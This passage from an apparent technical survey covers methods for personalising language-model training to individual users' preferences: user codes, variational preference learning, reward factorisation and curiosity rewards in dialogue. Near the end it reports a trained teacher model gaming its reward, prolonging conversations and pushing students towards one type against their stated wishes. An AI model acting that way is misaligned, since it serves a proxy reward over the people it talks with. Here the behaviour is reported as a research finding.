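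Li and colleagues' personalised version of DPO gives the code directly to the language model. In one design, each known user's code consists of a shared part and a personal offset. A new user's code has only the shared part, so the model gives them generic answers until the system has learned more about them. Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, including real conversations with 1,500 users.

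To test whether answers change in the right direction, *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) keeps the trained model and the prompts fixed and compares three codes: the user's own, another user's and the population mean. It also trains a separate model on the same data without any user code.

In the 70/30 example, an ideal policy would earn 0.96 with the right codes and about 0.15 with codes from random other users. The separate model would earn 0.27. As with the shuffling test, the drop from swapping codes overstates the benefit of personalisation, so the separate model is the better baseline.

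### Inferring a code from a few comparisons

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that later work builds on. An encoder network turns a few comparisons from one user into a probability distribution over codes $z$. The reward model uses a code drawn from this distribution to predict the same user's other choices. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a fixed prior, usually a standard normal.

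To train the policy, the method draws $z$ from the prior, scores behaviour with the reward for that $z$, and gives the same $z$ to the policy, $\pi(\cdot \mid s, z)$. After deployment, a new user answers a few comparisons, the encoder infers their $z$, and the policy uses it without needing the reward model.

Poddar and colleagues tested such policies on simulated control tasks. In a maze where users wanted the agent to go to different places, policies trained on rewards that didn't account for differences between users went to the wrong goal. The policy conditioned on the user code did about as well as one trained with the true goals. Choosing the most informative comparisons to show users gave the same performance with half as many questions. However, the baselines that ignored user differences lacked the code in both the reward model and the policy, so the experiments don't show what would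 happen if only the reward model had it.

Their language experiments measured only how often the reward model predicted a user's choices. With two types of simulated user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, the user code raised accuracy from 50% to 75% on a GPT-2 model. With four types, accuracy rose from 53% to 61%. The reward model can therefore distinguish users, but the experiments didn't test whether a language model trained with it would give them different answers.

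Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned rewards could differ greatly in scale between users. If the policy does not receive the code, users with larger rewards count for more in the average, and even if it does, larger rewards make the penalty for leaving the reference model relatively weaker. To fix this, they replace the raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer an outcome to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

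### When the reward model ignores the code

A reward model can receive a user code and still score answers the same way for every user. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this problem, called posterior collapse, in variational preference learning. The reward model receives the full prompt and both answers, so it can predict many choices without the code. The encoder can then reduce its penalty to zero by producing the same distribution for every user.

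Their remedy uses an imaginary user who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. If the encoder has learned anything about preferences, the two users should have different codes. In a run that worked, the average codes had opposite signs, while in a collapsed run they were identical. Kim and Kim therefore add a loss

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{swap}}$ are the average codes of the real and imaginary users. It is 0 when the codes point in opposite directions and 1 when they point in the same direction. A second term keeps the spread of the two distributions the same. The method also transforms the code into a more flexible distribution and lets it rescale the reward model's features.

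The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Active units are the parts of the code that vary noticeably across the test data.

| Reward model | Accuracy, two user types | Active units | Accuracy, four user types | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user code | 62.6% | n/a | 57.4% | n/a |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

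With four types, the older method's code collapsed completely and did not improve accuracy, while the swap-guided method gained about five points. With two types, 91% of the older method's code was active, but accuracy barely improved. A code can therefore vary between users without helping the reward model, so a tester should check the reward differences as well as the code.

With four types of user on the same model, adding only the swap loss, which uses the imaginary user, left the code collapsed. Adding only the flexible distribution raised accuracy to 59.1%, and adding both raised it to 62.1%.

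These accuracies aren't directly comparable with Poddar and colleagues' results, because their test with two user types left out pairs on which the users agreed. Kim and Kim also write that optimising a policy under the personalised reward will personalise its behaviour, but this is true only if the policy receives the code, as their design intends, or if each user gets a separate policy. They report results only for the reward model.

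### Applying the preference during decoding

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each user's reward as a weighted sum,

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

This has the same form as $w \cdot r$, except that the method learns the objectives $\phi$ from many users' comparisons instead of having a designer choose them. For a new user, only the weights $\lambda_i$ are unknown, and logistic regression can estimate them from a few answers. The system asks the questions whose answers are most uncertain under its current estimate. With 15 such questions, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones.

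The system applies the weights during decoding, either to select from a set of complete answers or to steer the text as the language model generates it. The language model never receives the weights, so the user code goes to the scoring component, which has to keep running while the system is in use.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 tested them. In each test pair, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a personalised revision of it. For the revision, the system asked GPT-4o for many versions in random styles and picked the one that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. The variety matters because the system, like a critic choosing among an actor's proposals, can pick only from the answers it has. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67%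 of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The abstract mentions ten responses per user, but this result used 15 comparisons.

The study doesn't show how much of the 67% comes from personalisation. People may prefer a revised answer to a first draft, or the scoring may favour answers that most people like. A third answer, chosen with another volunteer's weights, would have separated the effect of personalisation from these other explanations. All the volunteers were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in technical fields.

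Reward factorisation also did better than system prompts in tests with simulated users and a language model as the judge. When the model used prompts that people had written to describe how they wanted it to behave, its answers beat generic ones in 62% of comparisons. With reward factorisation, its answers won 77% after five responses per user and 80% after ten.

A personalised reward can also train the language model itself. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses one to fine-tune a Llama model, then includes the user's past preferences in the prompt at evaluation, where they act as a user code in text form. This works fully only if the training prompts include them too. Otherwise, training averages the personalised scores over users, and the model has to rely on its existing ability to follow preferences described in a prompt.

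### Learning about the user during a conversation

Even if a user has no history, the language model can infer their preference from their replies if those replies contain enough information. It doesn't need a user code in that case.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a teacher model to talk with simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, a separate classifier estimates the student's type from the conversation. The teacher earns an extra reward when the probability of the correct type rises:

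$$p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*),$$

where $u^*$ is the true type. The true type is needed only to compute this reward during training. In use, the teacher sees only the conversation.

The researchers compared three versions of the reward with a teacher trained without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which conversation was better:

| Extra reward | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
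| Rise in the probability of the correct type | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Rise in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| The probability itself, minus chance | 63% | 40.5% |

All three versions improved personalisation, but only the logarithmic version also won on quality.

The third version also made conversations longer. Suppose the classifier gives the correct type a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after one turn and 0.9 from then on. Rewarding the increases gives a total of 0.4 however long the conversation lasts. Rewarding the probability itself adds another 0.4 for every further turn, so the teacher gets more reward by prolonging the conversation.

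Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that adding rewards of the first kind doesn't change which policy is best. This can't fully explain their results, because the main reward in this task ignored the student's type, so a policy could be best for that reward without adapting to the student. But the theorem doesn't cover a short conversation whose final probability still counts towards the reward. The rises in probability then add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the teacher is rewarded for revealing the student's type by the end.

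The researchers also tried rewarding the classifier's certainty, whether or not its prediction was correct. The teacher then tended to push every student towards one type. In one conversation, a student asked for stories and the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. The teacher can raise the classifier's certainty by steering the conversation, without learning anything about the student.

### Hidden user information in newer training methods

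Newer training methods for conversations also hide the user's preference from the language model. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), the model receives the conversation and a description of the user, but has to infer the preference over at most eight rounds. A simulated user receives the preference and acts on it without stating it directly. The method builds on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses with each other and has no critic that could receive the preference.

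*Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) instead gives hidden user information to a teacher, which is the same language model with the simulated user's inner concerns added to its prompt. The student sees only the conversation and learns to match the teacher. As in the Heaven-Hell task, copying such a teacher may not teach the student to ask for information. A second training stage rewards turns that move the user towards acceptance, which could partly make up for this.

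Critics in recent language-model training more often receive answers than user preferences. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes SWEET-RL, an earlier method for training with simulated users, in which the critic receives the reference solution. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tested critics with extra information on four reasoning set-ups and found higher training rewards than with an ordinary critic in all four. The largest gain came in Sudoku, where the language model fills in one cell per turn and the critic receives the completed grid.

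Venkatraman and colleagues' proof would also cover a critic that receives a user's lasting preference. As with the privileged critics in robotics, this extra input would change only the noise in the updates. The proof would not cover a critic that receives the user's reaction to the current answer, because that reaction depends on what the model writes.

The Sudoku result may not carry over to user preferences. The language model can work out the completed grid from the clues, but a prompt such as "explain photosynthesis" doesn't show whether the user wants one paragraph or five.

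Extra information can also make a critic overfit its training data. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, giving the critic the reference answers made training rewards rise faster, but performance on a separate mathematics test peaked earlier and then fell. A critic that receives user codes might similarly overfit if the training data contain only a few users.
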